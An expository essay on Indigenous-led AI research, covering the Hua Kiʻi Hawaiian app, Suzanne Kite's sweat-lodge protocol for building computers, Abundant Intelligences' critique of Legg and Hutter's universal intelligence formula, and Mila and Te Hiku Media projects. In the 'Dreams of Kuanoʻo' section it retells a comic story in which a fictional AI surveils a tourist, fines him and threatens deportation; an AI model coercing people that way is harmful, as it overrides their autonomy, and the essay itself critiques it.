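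They tried to supply the missing detail by turning ethics into standards, standards into protocols and protocols into code. In one thought experiment, a man treats a smart fridge as a brother. In the kinship systems they drew on, a man must avoid exchanging goods directly with his mother-in-law, so they asked whether the man or the fridge should be punished if the fridge gave her his yogurt. The joke led to the practical idea that software could flag certain decisions and wait for a qualified person to approve them, much as kinship rules already mark some exchanges as off limits.

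Their larger experiment used a genetic algorithm, which searches for a good solution by combining promising candidates over many generations. The candidates often become too similar after a few generations. To prevent this, the team decided which candidates could mate using the marriage rules of the Murri, Aboriginal peoples of Queensland and New South Wales. The team said these rules had kept small populations genetically healthy. It sorted the candidates into four male and four female groups. Each male group could mate with only one female group, and fixed rules determined which groups their offspring joined.

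The team deliberately gave the coding to non-Indigenous programmers and predicted that it would go wrong. The programmers left out death, so the population grew until they had to cull it. They kept the fittest candidates, and several groups died out. The programmers refilled those groups at random, and the system did no better than random selection. A second version gave candidates a lifespan of three generations, but it needed a rule for birth rates. That version failed too, because birth rates are women's knowledge and the only team member briefing the programmers was a man.

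The experiment can't establish Abdilla and colleagues' conclusion that Indigenous knowledge doesn't work when people remove it from its context, because they had no version by Indigenous programmers for comparison. Keeping only the fittest would also have broken the marriage rules, whoever did it. But they deserve credit for publishing a failure, which shows how much work it takes to turn the fourth guideline into a working program. ANAT's *Indigenous Protocols and Artificial Intelligence Prototype 2021* page describes a further prototype stage later that year.

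Cost is another obstacle. Tikanga in Technology, a Māori research project that included Whaanga, had hoped to explore new ways of making technology Indigenous. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, it ended up adapting existing systems, and the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan judged that an entirely Māori generative model would be too expensive.

Other researchers mostly use the position paper as a reference. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) recommends it as a more specific guide than general rules for research with Indigenous peoples, and adds that AI researchers still discuss the ethics of such research very little. The position paper was also on the program of a two-hour online class in March 2026, according to Skins Workshops' *University of British Columbia / Indigenous AI and 7th Gen Tech Design* page. The class is weak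 evidence of wider influence, because a participant in the first Honolulu workshop co-directs the network behind it. The working group went on to Abundant Intelligences, a research program covered in a later section.

### Who leads the research

*Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review by Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues (*Big Data & Society*, 2025), sorts the research into four categories. Two are about using AI to support Indigenous knowledge, one is about the harm AI can do to Indigenous peoples, and the fourth, where the Honolulu work belongs, is about how Indigenous knowledge could improve AI.

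According to Sapignoli and Hudson, the review found 53 peer-reviewed publications from roughly the decade up to 2023, and Indigenous people led only six of them, or about 11 percent. The count excludes community reports that were not peer-reviewed, where some Indigenous-led work appears. It also ends just as chatbots were becoming popular, so the share may have changed since.

Sapignoli and Hudson still saw a shortage of Indigenous-led projects in 2026. They point out that research grants are often the main source of money for this work, and that funders frequently make communities adapt their plans to outside frameworks. The Honolulu organizers also depended on a grant, and they thank a CIFAR staff member for helping shape the workshops.

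## Two designs from the workshops: a Hawaiian language app and a Lakota method for building computers

During the second Honolulu workshop, six participants built a Hawaiian language app in a week, and Suzanne Kite described a way to build computers that follows Lakota ceremony. Both projects started from values like those in the guidelines. Such values might change what people build, or only how they build it.

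### From photo to word

The app is called Hua Kiʻi. Someone who points a phone at a fire hydrant gets back the words *paipu kinai ahi*. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group explains how it works:

1. The user opens a web page on a phone and takes a photo, which the phone sends to a server.
2. An image recognition program on the server picks the closest match from a list of 90 kinds of object and returns its English name.
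3. The app looks up the English name in a table and shows the Hawaiian word for it.

The recognition program, MobileNet, is a small neural network that Google researchers designed for phones. The team used a version already trained to recognize the 90 categories using COCO, a public collection of labeled photographs. The team made the table and the screens. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, used a script to search an online Hawaiian dictionary for the 90 English names. Noelani Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, who is a musician and graduate student, then corrected the results and supplied the missing words.

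### The English underneath

Every Hawaiian word in the app depends on an English one. The team first looked at a program that recognized a thousand kinds of object. It could identify a dog's breed but had no category for "dog", and translating all the subcategories was too much work. The shorter list was manageable, but it reflects what was familiar to the people who compiled it. It includes skis, for which the team found no Hawaiian word, but leaves out taro, the elder brother in the story Arista told in the 2018 essay. A learner who photographs a taro plant will get the word for a potted plant at best.

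The table also allows only one Hawaiian word for each English name, which is a problem when the two languages categorize things differently. The team's example is *ʻapu*, which refers only to a coconut cut in half to serve as a vessel. The table could include it only by mistranslating it as "cup".

Hawaiian speakers don't always agree on words. Arista and Nāhuewai couldn't settle on one for "backpack", so they asked on social media. People from Maui and Hawaiʻi Island favored one set of terms, and people from Oʻahu and Kauaʻi favored another. Arista wants a dictionary that records such differences. But the team planned to let users vote for the best word, and since most of the state's people live on Oʻahu, Oʻahu's terms could win every vote.

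The Hawaiian scholar Mary Kawena Pukui did much of the work on the last generation of Hawaiian dictionaries, so they aren't simply a colonial product. But Arista objects that their definitions are static and leave out history and context. As of 2020, every Hawaiian dictionary also explained the words in another language, such as English or Japanese. Pukui often said that people with very large vocabularies still had more to learn if they missed "words sweetly spoken and sourly meant", which an app that names 90 objects can't help them recognize.

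The team admitted that it had made an English app "with a veneer of Hawaiian". To keep learners from thinking in English, it used icons instead of written instructions. This is a sensible way to immerse a beginner, but if the program mistakes a bowl for a cup, a learner with no English label to reveal the error will learn the Hawaiian word for "cup" as the word for "bowl". The team planned to show the program's confidence level and list other possible words, which would partly fix this.

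### What the team did differently

The team's values mostly affected how it worked. Its members were Cheyenne, Crow, Māori, Hawaiian, and Gadigal and Dunghutti from Australia. They considered starting with one of their other languages but chose Hawaiian because they were guests in Hawaiʻi. On earlier projects, developers had too often treated Arista and Nāhuewai as "consultants" who could make a commercial product look authentic. On this one, the two helped come up with the idea, and Nāhuewai named the app. *Hua* means both "word" and "fruit", and *kiʻi* can mean "image" or "to pluck", so the name is also an invitation to pick the language, like fruit, before it falls and goes to waste.

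The app is less distinctive. The team learned that a Māori app, Kupu, already used a similar design, and a company with a licensed dictionary and no protocol could have built the same three steps. Fluent speakers on the team made the table more accurate, but any careful translator would also aim for accuracy. An app built around things that matter in Hawaiian life would have needed its own recognition program, which takes hundreds of photos of each object, and the team had neither the photos nor the time.

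The Cheyenne version only listed the five most likely translations for each object, and a person still had to check them. The team also wanted the app to choose a language from the phone's location, but left this undone. Many places have no usable digital map for this purpose, and where territories overlap, drawing a boundary means taking a side in a land dispute.

A later version, *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021*, lets other communities add their own words by editing a single file. This makes the tool easy to share, but the instructions don't explain how to change the list of objects, so each new language version keeps the original ones, including skis. More capable systems need far more data. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025) describes Lauleo, an app that records people reading Hawaiian phrases aloud. The Māori organization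 Te Hiku Media, covered in a later section, developed it with Hawaiian language groups.

### "Dreams of Kuanoʻo"

The team saw Hua Kiʻi as a first step toward Kuanoʻo, an imagined assistant that would translate speech and tell stories about the land where its user is standing. Michael Running Wolf, the Northern Cheyenne engineer who built the app's server side, wrote a comic story about it.

In "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", Hawaiʻi is independent again, as a Queendom. A retired American marketing executive, who once served there in the US Army, flies in for a holiday and has to wear a headset that charges him for every five seconds of English he speaks in public. He can avoid the charge in "free speech zones", but those have an entry fee, and the wait for the tiki bars in Waikīkī is ten hours. Kuanoʻo then takes over, looks up his driving record and credit history, finds his name in an Interpol oil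 sting, and doubles his rate, partly because his friendliness score is only 3.4. When he calls her a "con woman", the score drops to 3.32. If it falls below 3.3, he faces a fine and deportation.

Much of the comedy comes from the reversal, in which an American has to pay to speak his own language after governments outlawed the languages of the people on Running Wolf's team.

Kuanoʻo serves values that many people at the workshops shared. She promotes the Hawaiian language, insists on an honest history of the American annexation, which she will test the visitor on, and expects courtesy toward neighbors. But she also constantly coerces the visitor. He whistles a polite greeting to the Japanese tourists beside him, in the invented language they speak, only after she threatens to deport him, so nobody can tell whether he has become more polite.

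Kuanoʻo, an AI, boasts that she has been interrupting the official history lesson for five years and no one has complained. "That's because they're scared of you," another AI replies. Complaining also costs money by the minute, and the operators speak Hawaiian, so a designer could not infer from the lack of complaints that people approve of the system.

A country can set conditions for its visitors, and this visitor did not have to come. The same rules would be much harder to defend if they applied to residents. Arista writes that most Hawaiians can't acquire Hawaiian at home, and that learning it as if it were a foreign language is a lasting grief. Charging them for speaking English would punish them for a loss that colonization caused.

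Running Wolf doesn't comment on the scoring. His essay after the story is about the technology, and he ends it by saying that Kuanoʻo is within reach. He presumably means the translator, not the deportations. But the workshop guidelines don't clearly rule out the deportations, because they require a system to answer first to its own community, which doesn't include tourists.

The same position paper includes Michelle Lee Brown's design for a virtual-reality game, which enforces its rules more gently. An AI eel teaches players in Basque, but only in the right season and phase of the moon. If a player quits without ending the session properly, the eel may not appear next time, so the player may miss a lesson but isn't fined.

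### Eleven steps from a sweat lodge to a computer

"How to Build Anything Ethically", a chapter in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's position paper, turns Kite's argument about stones in the 2018 essay into a procedure. She wrote it in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and Scott Benesiinaabandan. Kite models the procedure on building a sweat lodge, a willow-framed structure where Lakota people pray and purify themselves in steam from heated stones. Someone who follows the whole protocol can be sure they have built the lodge in a "Good Way", a Lakota expression for ethical conduct. Kite pairs each step with one for building a computer.

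| Step | Sweat lodge | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apprentice | Tend the fire for someone else and learn from elders | Study with people who know computing, ethics and mining |
| 2. Identify the need | Establish that the community needs a place for prayer and medicine | Explain why anyone needs the device |
| 3. Identify stakeholders | Include stones, plants, animals, people and spirits | Include the raw materials, the places they come from, and everyone who makes, moves or uses the device |
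| 4. Gather materials | Offer tobacco for the willows and make sure the buffalo died in a Good Way | Pay fair wages, repair mined land, and work toward using no newly mined material |
| 5. Construct | Pray each time two willow poles cross | Give the circuits a symbolic design as well as a working one, and offer tobacco at each step |
| 6. Prepare the inside | Have a trained Fire Keeper build the fire that heats the stones | Take special care with the processor and memory, where the builder may locate the AI |
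| 7. Wake it up | Sing to wake the spirits of the stones | Start the software |
| 8. Run the algorithm | Let the songs, in a chosen order, do the main work | Design the code and training data in a Good Way too |
| 9. Transform | Turn water into steam | Turn electric current into information people can understand |
| 10. Announce | Hold a feast for the new object's spirit | Name the computer and introduce it to the stakeholders |
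| 11. Plan for its death | Reuse the lodge or return it to the earth | Make the device repairable and recyclable, and stay responsible for it |

Kite doesn't ask anyone to think of a computer as sacred, but some steps require little of an engineer who doesn't believe in spirits, since every computer already starts its software and turns current into information. The third, fourth and eleventh steps would require manufacturers to do much more than they usually do. A company that can't trace its cobalt fails the fourth, and a phone with a glued-in battery probably fails the eleventh.

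The second step could be the most powerful, because it lets a community decide that it doesn't need the device at all. Kite's example misses this opportunity because it assumes that someone needs the AI. People need a sweat lodge for purification, prayer and medicine, but the stated need for the computer is to host an AI program in an object made in a Good Way.

The comparison is weakest for raw materials. Stover says that people shouldn't take what "can't be replaced in a reasonable amount of time", and that it is better to look elsewhere than to wipe out a whole family of willows. Taken strictly, this rule forbids mining, because copper ore doesn't grow back as willows do in a few years. That is why Kite wants research into devices that eventually need no mined materials. Recycling can't fully replace mining while the world keeps making more computers, because the old machines don't contain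 enough metal for the new ones.

Hardware is one of eight "protocol streams" that Kite thinks an ethical AI needs. Others cover how people collect the data, write the code, compensate those affected and oversee the finished system. She lists eleven questions to ask in each stream. Kite acknowledges that some of her ideas aren't possible yet and that others would require a radical change in how technology companies are run. The announcement for a talk she gave four years after the workshop, University of Waterloo's *How to Build Anything Ethically* (2023), repeats both warnings.

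### Braids, dreams and small datasets

Kite's best-known instrument is a long braid of artificial hair with sensors and wires inside, which she first built with James Hurwitz and then expanded with Devin Ronneberg. According to ArtReview's *Kite*, a machine-learning program called the Wekinator learns her movements as she bends the braid and drapes it over her body, and adjusts the sound to match. The magazine calls the movements she teaches the program a "Lakȟóta dataset".

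Kite made every example in the dataset herself, so she knows where they all came from and doesn't need anyone else's consent. But a dataset like this is only enough for a small job. The performance *Pȟehíŋ kiŋ líla akhíšoke (Her hair was heavy)* (2019) also includes a paranoid, rambling voice that asks whether it is real. MIT List Visual Arts Center's exhibition brochure *List Projects 31* (2025) says the voice's words came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages, so this part of the work draws on the writing of many strangers.

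*Wičháȟpi Wóihaŋbleya (Dreamlike Star)* (2024) began with three months of Kite's dreams. She translated them into geometric symbols using a "shape kit" that the Lakȟóta designer Sadie Red Wing based on women's quillwork. The symbols became an arrangement of stones on a mirrored floor, and the arrangement is also a score for musicians. When Kite performs the piece, she walks among the stones while sensors on her body and braid distort the sound and video. ArtReview describes the stone patterns as AI translations of the dreams, but in the museum's more detailed account, Kite translated the dreams herself.

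AI has a modest role in both cases. Kite told the magazine that AI is an instrument or a vessel, not a collaborator. But the MIT List Visual Arts Center describes one of her smaller stone scores as a collaboration with the stones.

Lakȟóta values shape these works much more than Hawaiian values shaped Hua Kiʻi. They influence the symbols, the data and the software's purpose, but their effect on the hardware is harder to see. The materials list for *Ínyan Iyé (Telling Rock)* (2019), an installation of braids that visitors can handle, includes gold, silver, copper and silicon alongside song and "machine learning decisions". Few artists list the metals in their circuits, but this list doesn't name any mines, and Kite's fourth step depends on knowing them.

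She has kept developing the more ceremonial steps. In a text accompanying diagrams published by the Vera List Center (2021), she writes that "we must feast our technological tools" and try to give more gifts than we receive.

Kite now directs the Wíhaŋble S’a Center for Indigenous AI at Bard College in New York State. Rural Intelligence's *Lakota-led AI research explores ethics through Indigenous knowledge* describes the center's open house in March 2026, where visitors scraped a deer hide. With a $500,000 federal grant, the center bought a machine that records brain activity, which researchers are using to test whether beadwork puts people into a state like dreaming. Machine learning helps them interpret the recordings faster. They may well find a resemblance, but that wouldn't confirm Kite's belief that the designs come "from another realm". The center also plans to store the brain and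 dream data on sovereign Indigenous land, under rules that elders define.

Some of the center's work does not obviously use AI. MoMA PS1's *Tom Thayer, Chang Yuchen & Kameelah Janan Rasheed, Kite* (2026) credits the center for *Four Handdreamers*, an improvisation for violin, saxophone and percussion that the New York museum scheduled for May 30, 2026. Kite told Rural Intelligence that Indigenous-led AI research "often does not look like ChatGPT or Claude".

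She also complained that people criticize Indigenous communities for using new technology at all, then expect them to use it more ethically than anyone else does. That double standard is a good reason not to scold Kite for performing with ordinary processors, but she has set a strict standard herself. She wrote in 2020 that nobody can make AI ethically until its physical components are made ethically. So far her method has changed how she uses computers more than how anyone manufactures them.

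## Abundant Intelligences: a research program on what intelligence is

Kite's center at Bard College is one branch of Abundant Intelligences, an international research program that Jason Edward Lewis and Hēmi Whaanga direct. The program starts from its founders' view that AI researchers use the word "intelligence" too narrowly.

In their 2024 paper, Lewis, Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez, a postdoctoral fellow, write that AI has an "epistemology problem" and not an ethics problem. Epistemology is the study of what counts as knowledge. When software for screening job applicants is biased, a company may order an ethics review or look for better data. Lewis and colleagues think such responses come too late, because the engineers have already decided what is worth knowing about a person.

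"Abundant Intelligences" blames this narrow view of knowledge only "in part" for AI's failures and doesn't estimate how large that part is. Some failures have more ordinary causes. A speech recognizer may do badly on a language with few speakers because few recordings exist, and a new theory of intelligence wouldn't change that.

They mainly criticize the idea that intelligence is a property of one agent, as height is a property of one person. The example they examine most closely comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who both later worked at Google DeepMind.

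### One number for every agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and derives its own from what they have in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts, and an environment is whatever it has to deal with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

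Legg and Hutter then turned the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
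- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\sum$ means adding up the weighted rewards from every environment in $E$.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

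Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in an environment that takes 3 bits to describe, and 0.5 in one that takes 10 bits. The first adds 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.1, to its score. The second adds 0.5 × 1/1024, or about 0.0005. Simple environments therefore count for far more than complex ones.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

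Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess brilliantly and did nothing else, would get a very low score. But nobody can calculate exact scores, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is "not straightforward".

Lewis and colleagues like that this definition makes intelligence depend on how an agent and its environment interact, but they object that it treats the agent as self-contained. If a girl catches plenty of fish because her grandmother showed her where to stand and her cousins mended the net, the formula would credit the whole catch to her. Lewis and colleagues argue that people always arrive in an existing "web of relations" that matters as much to intelligence as the individual does.

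### Whether a racist history counts against the formula

Lewis and colleagues also object to where the definition came from. Legg and Hutter quote a definition by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, from a statement that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1994. The definition lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly, but the statement goes on to rank racial groups by average IQ, placing Black and Hispanic people below white people. Lewis and colleagues write that Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence "relies heavily" on this framework.

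The order of Legg and Hutter's paper suggests otherwise. They derive their definition from the ten others, none of which is Gottfredson's, and bring hers in afterwards for comparison. The mathematics comes from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an imaginary agent that would get the highest possible score, and that work drew on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The formula includes neither IQ nor race, so rejecting everything Gottfredson believed about race would leave it unchanged.

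The history does weaken Legg and Hutter's evidence that experts broadly agree about what intelligence is and how to measure it. They cite Gottfredson's statement, which they call "fairly mainstream" because 52 experts signed it. According to Lewis and colleagues, Gottfredson had asked 131 researchers, so only 40 percent signed, while 48 refused and 31 didn't answer. Only ten of the signatories were experts on measuring intelligence, and twenty, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main source of funding for studies meant to prove Black people genetically inferior.

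The historical argument is stronger when directed at the idea of a single scale. Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that their measure places every agent on one scale. Lewis and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Cave, who traces how colonizers and eugenicists used rankings by intelligence to justify conquest and to decide who should have children. They also had to believe that whoever scores higher has a right to rule. Someone can accept the scale and reject that belief, though peoples conquered on these grounds have good reason to be suspicious of a new scale.

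Other critics dispute the formula's content. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Lewis and colleagues could also have challenged Legg and Hutter's claim that their definition avoids the standards of any particular culture because computation isn't the product of one. The length of the shortest program depends on which basic computer runs it. Legg and Hutter concede that choosing a different computer can change how agents rank, and that nobody has found an elegant solution.

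### Whether a relational definition would produce a different system

Lewis and colleagues want researchers to treat intelligence as something that arises among people, land and tools. A defender of the formula could reply that it already allows for this. Legg and Hutter write that "culture is a part of the agent's environment", so the grandmother and the cousins are part of the environment, $\mu$. Anything that acts can be the agent, $\pi$, so a whole village could be one. The reward could depend on the health of a river. If this is right, the relational definition only describes the same system in different words.

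The reply is correct about what the formula can express, but the formula also ranks agents, and the two approaches differ on that ranking. Describing one valley in Hawaiʻi would take an enormous number of bits, so knowing that valley superbly adds almost nothing to an agent's $\Upsilon$. The knowledge that Lewis and colleagues want to build on is mostly of this kind, developed by one people in one place. Legg and Hutter could answer that they set out to measure general ability, which an expert on one valley doesn't have. They would be right, but so would Lewis and colleagues in valuing the expert's knowledge, which a farmer in the valley would need.

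A relational view could also change what developers measure, and therefore what software they build. Imagine two programs that teach an endangered language. One answers every question perfectly, so learners never need to call their grandparents. The other can answer fewer questions and often sends learners to a fluent speaker. The first would do better on any test of the software alone, but the second might do better if developers measured how many families spoke the language at home five years later.

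They could adopt that test without a new theory of intelligence, though. Lewis and colleagues observe that most AI researchers don't seem concerned with defining intelligence, which weakens their own argument. If engineers rarely think about the definition, correcting it won't change much of what they build. Lewis and colleagues can reply that the assumption remains, unstated, in the tests engineers use and the products companies sell, but then it is the tests and products that need changing.

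### Six years, three axes and four pods

The program's main grant, from a Canadian government fund for high-risk research, is worth almost 23 million Canadian dollars, according to The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI*. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge* gives the amount in US dollars, about 17 million. The grant funds six years of work, from March 1, 2023 to February 28, 2029. On the program's website, Lewis and colleagues list 48 investigators and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes and 8 community organizations. The team includes people from 16 Indigenous communities, including some communities in Africa, which were not represented at the Honolulu workshops.

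"Abundant" refers to leaving future generations more than one takes, sharing generously, and giving back. Lewis and colleagues contrast this with a "scarcity mindset" that they think drives companies to extract and exploit. But some things are scarce regardless of mindset. For example, an elder who is one of the last fluent speakers of a language has limited free time, which a research team can easily use up.

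The work has three parts, which the program calls axes. All three run throughout the grant, but each gets more attention for two years:

| Axis | Main years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | 1 and 2 | Find ways to combine Indigenous knowledge with the methods AI researchers use |
| Imaginaries | 3 and 4 | Have communities imagine and design the AI they would want |
| Intelligences | 5 and 6 | Work on technical problems in AI and build prototypes |

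December 2026 falls in the fourth year, so the program won't put its main effort into the technical work until March 2027.

The second axis uses future imaginaries as a method. Workshop participants picture a future in which AI rests on their own community's values, then turn it into stories, artworks or designs. The program hopes eventually to derive technical specifications from these. The first residency took place in May and June 2023 at an arts center in California, with eleven residents, including Kite and Archer Pechawis. They discussed, among other things, how AI could help humans and non-humans flourish. Abundant Intelligences' *Montalvo Residency Report* lists five discussion topics as outcomes, such as "science as ritual", but no designs or specifications.

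Such a workshop can help a group find out what it wants, which is hard to do while reacting to someone else's product, but it can't show that what the group imagines will work. The last step matters a lot because an engineer can't do much with "AI should respect our dreams" but can build software that deletes a recording when the dreamer asks.

Most of the research takes place in local groups called pods. Lewis told The Eastern Door that researchers can easily promise to collaborate with an Indigenous community "and then not actually do it", and that the pods are there to keep the work close to the people it concerns. The 2024 paper describes four:

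- **Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi Pod**, at universities in Alberta and Ontario. It wants AI systems to draw on Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) and Niitsitapi (Blackfoot) stories, songs and poems, and to use them to animate virtual versions of important places.
- **Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina Pod**, at the University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu. It is working on AI that helps people care for soil.
- **Aotearoa Pod**, in New Zealand. Its members hold *wānanga*, or intensive discussions, in Māori communal spaces to work out how AI could give a fuller Māori picture of data about language, health and family connections. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, supports it.
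- **Wíhaŋble S'a Pod**, at Kite's center. It works on dreams, Lakota art and song, and wearable devices. SSHRC's *Indigenous-Led AI*, an account from one of the Canadian funders, describes the plan as applying Lakota design principles to wearable AI.

### Turning Hawaiian soil into data

The soil project grew out of Noelani Arista's pun on AI and the Hawaiian word for land in the 2018 essay. Lewis and colleagues criticize existing AI farming tools for focusing on getting as much as possible out of the ground. The Hawaiian team wants software that combines soil science with Hawaiian knowledge of a piece of land's history to help people decide what to do with it. The team also plans to show both kinds of information together on screens that surround the viewer.

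Each project is supposed to go through six phases, which can overlap. Lewis and colleagues don't apply them to the soil project step by step, so the last column here is an illustration.

| Phase | What the team does | What this could mean for soil |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Listen to community members and build trust | Learn how growers judge a field and what they feel they owe it |
| Imagine | Picture how their knowledge and computing could fit together | Sketch a tool that helps restore land as well as farm it |
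| Formalize | Put the knowledge into a form that machines can read | Record place names, field histories and practices alongside soil measurements |
| Develop | Build datasets, models and algorithms | Train a model to suggest what to plant and what to leave alone |
| Implement | Test prototypes and revise them with the community | Let growers try the tool and correct it |
| Integrate | Make the tool part of community life | Growers use it, and their community governs it |

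"Formalize" is the hardest phase, but soil science is already suited to it because it produces numerical measurements. Hawaii Business' *New Soil Lab Helps Rejuvenate the ʻĀina* describes a separate Honolulu company whose machine heats a soil sample to 1,150 degrees Celsius, measures its carbon and nitrogen, and sends the numbers to a computer.

Suppose a family leaves one terrace unplanted because of a promise to the people who farmed it before them. The database lists it as "fallow", just like the terrace next door, which is unplanted because its owner has a bad back. A program looking for unused land would suggest planting both. The team could add a column for reasons and enter "promise", but the program would still need a rule for how much a promise matters in a year when food is short. The family would have settled that by talking it over. Some families would not want the promise in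 a database at all.

Soil science loses information too, since a carbon percentage leaves out most of what a farmer notices in a handful of earth. This does no harm when the missing details wouldn't have changed the decision, but the person entering the data often can't tell which ones would have.

There is some tension in the program's argument. Lewis and colleagues criticize computer science for forcing experience into binary terms so that machines can process it, but the third step of their own method does a version of this. The important difference is that the community takes part and can refuse. The residents in California had already asked what gets excluded when people translate Indigenous knowledge into other forms. The 2024 paper lists as its most serious risk that the two kinds of knowledge may be too different to combine.

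A partial remedy is to leave some things out on purpose. The terrace's entry could just read "ask the family". Abdilla's team similarly suggests that software should flag certain decisions and wait for a qualified person. This takes little effort and leaves the promise with the people who made it, although the tool then can't run without them.

*Is indigenous science really science?* (Coyne, 2026), a November blog post, quotes Running Horse Collin, who wrote in the journal *Science* that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework". One reason is that the written sources AI learns from contain little Indigenous knowledge. Another is that the vocabulary of that knowledge is hard, though not impossible, to translate. If so, the soil project's team can't skip the formalize phase by using an off-the-shelf chatbot.

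Coyne, a biologist, defines knowledge as justified true belief and thinks the journals should not promote "indigenous science" as a partner to ordinary science. Lewis and colleagues would reply that Indigenous knowledge also includes observing, forming hypotheses and testing them. The two sides can test claims about soil without agreeing on what to call this knowledge. If growers say a practice restores depleted soil, someone can sample fields where it is used and similar fields where it isn't, and compare them after a few years.

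The six phases need a test of whether a system's advice helps the soil. In the implement phase, knowledge holders check that the system reflects their knowledge and priorities. This is a good way to find out whether the team formalized the knowledge faithfully, but a faithful system could still give advice that doesn't help.

### What existed by late 2026

Abundant Intelligences had published no evaluation of a working AI system by late 2026. The program scheduled most of its technical work for later, and it started slowly. After the 2024 paper came out, Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of the previous year "putting the plumbing in place", which meant hiring staff and writing policies.

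Its academic output includes the 2024 paper, which is mainly a research plan, and a conference panel by Lewis and colleagues. The pods have also held public events. Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, a participating Māori university in New Zealand, lists a November 2024 discussion of AI, language and power.

The program's most visible results are artworks. Hess Gallery's *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* describes an exhibition held in Lethbridge, Alberta, from October 2025 to January 2026. The exhibition followed two years of experiments and showed work by nine artists, including virtual environments, game design, quillwork and paintings. Elders advised the artists throughout. By then the program had five pods, and the Alberta group was called simply the Niitsitapi Pod.

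Some early prototypes exist. When the University of Hawaiʻi announced the grant, it showed one, software that visualizes the opening lines of the Kumulipo, a Hawaiian creation chant. But judging by what the research program had published, its promised soil tool, design guidelines and new models were still plans.

The program and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, hosted the second Indigenous AI Gathering on July 16 and 17, 2026. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) reports more than 45 speakers, over 230 people attending in person and over 600 watching online. Participants kept returning to a few subjects, including the need for Indigenous peoples to own the infrastructure that holds their data.

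The gathering was also the final day of Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, a separate training program that Mila runs for First Nations, Inuit and Métis participants. In 2025, 21 people built eight prototypes, according to Mila's *The second cohort of Indigenous Pathfinders* (2025). The winner used GPS tracking, drones and soil samples to help bring back buffalo herds. Mila's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2026) describes six more prototypes, which teams developed during a seven-week course:

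| Prototype | What it is for |
|---|---|
| LandLens (joint winner) | Combines satellite images and environmental data so that a nation can see how decades of development add up before it judges a new proposal |
| SAI Cheese (joint winner) | Gives advice on dental care and collects health data for communities. Tooth decay affects 85 percent of Inuit children aged three to five |
| visRecall | Teaches Nsyilxcn, the Syilx Okanagan language, by pairing parts of words with pictures |
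| Portage | Helps Indigenous teachers plan lessons and tutor students, using a community's own knowledge base |
| DataSov AI | Lets a community search its records with AI on its own private network |
| Fieldnote | Turns a social worker's rough notes into a full case note and leaves decisions to the social worker |

Mila reports no evaluation of these projects, which is unsurprising after seven weeks. A jury can judge whether an idea is promising and well presented, but testing whether SAI Cheese works would require comparing tooth decay in children whose families do and don't use it. The two winning teams get a residency at Mila to develop their projects further.

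The six apply fairly ordinary techniques to problems the teams' communities care about, and several keep the data under community control. None seems to need a new definition of intelligence, so they support the program's case for Indigenous people building their own AI much better than its case about epistemology.

The database behind visRecall offers a practical answer to the trouble with formalizing knowledge. It has three tiers, running from public material to sacred knowledge that never circulates, because the designers accepted that some knowledge should stay restricted. Whether the tiers work will depend on who sorts the material into them.

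## Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition

Abundant Intelligences is still mostly a plan, but Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that supports its New Zealand pod, already runs an AI system that turns spoken Māori into text. Te Hiku trained the system on recordings from its own archive and from volunteers, and has refused to sell technology companies the rights to this data.

### From a radio archive to 300 hours of labelled speech

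Te Hiku is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five iwi (tribes). According to its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), it began in December 1990. Its staff interviewed elders who had grown up speaking Māori, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. Governments had tried for generations to replace the language with English, and by 2024 only about 71,000 people spoke it fluently.

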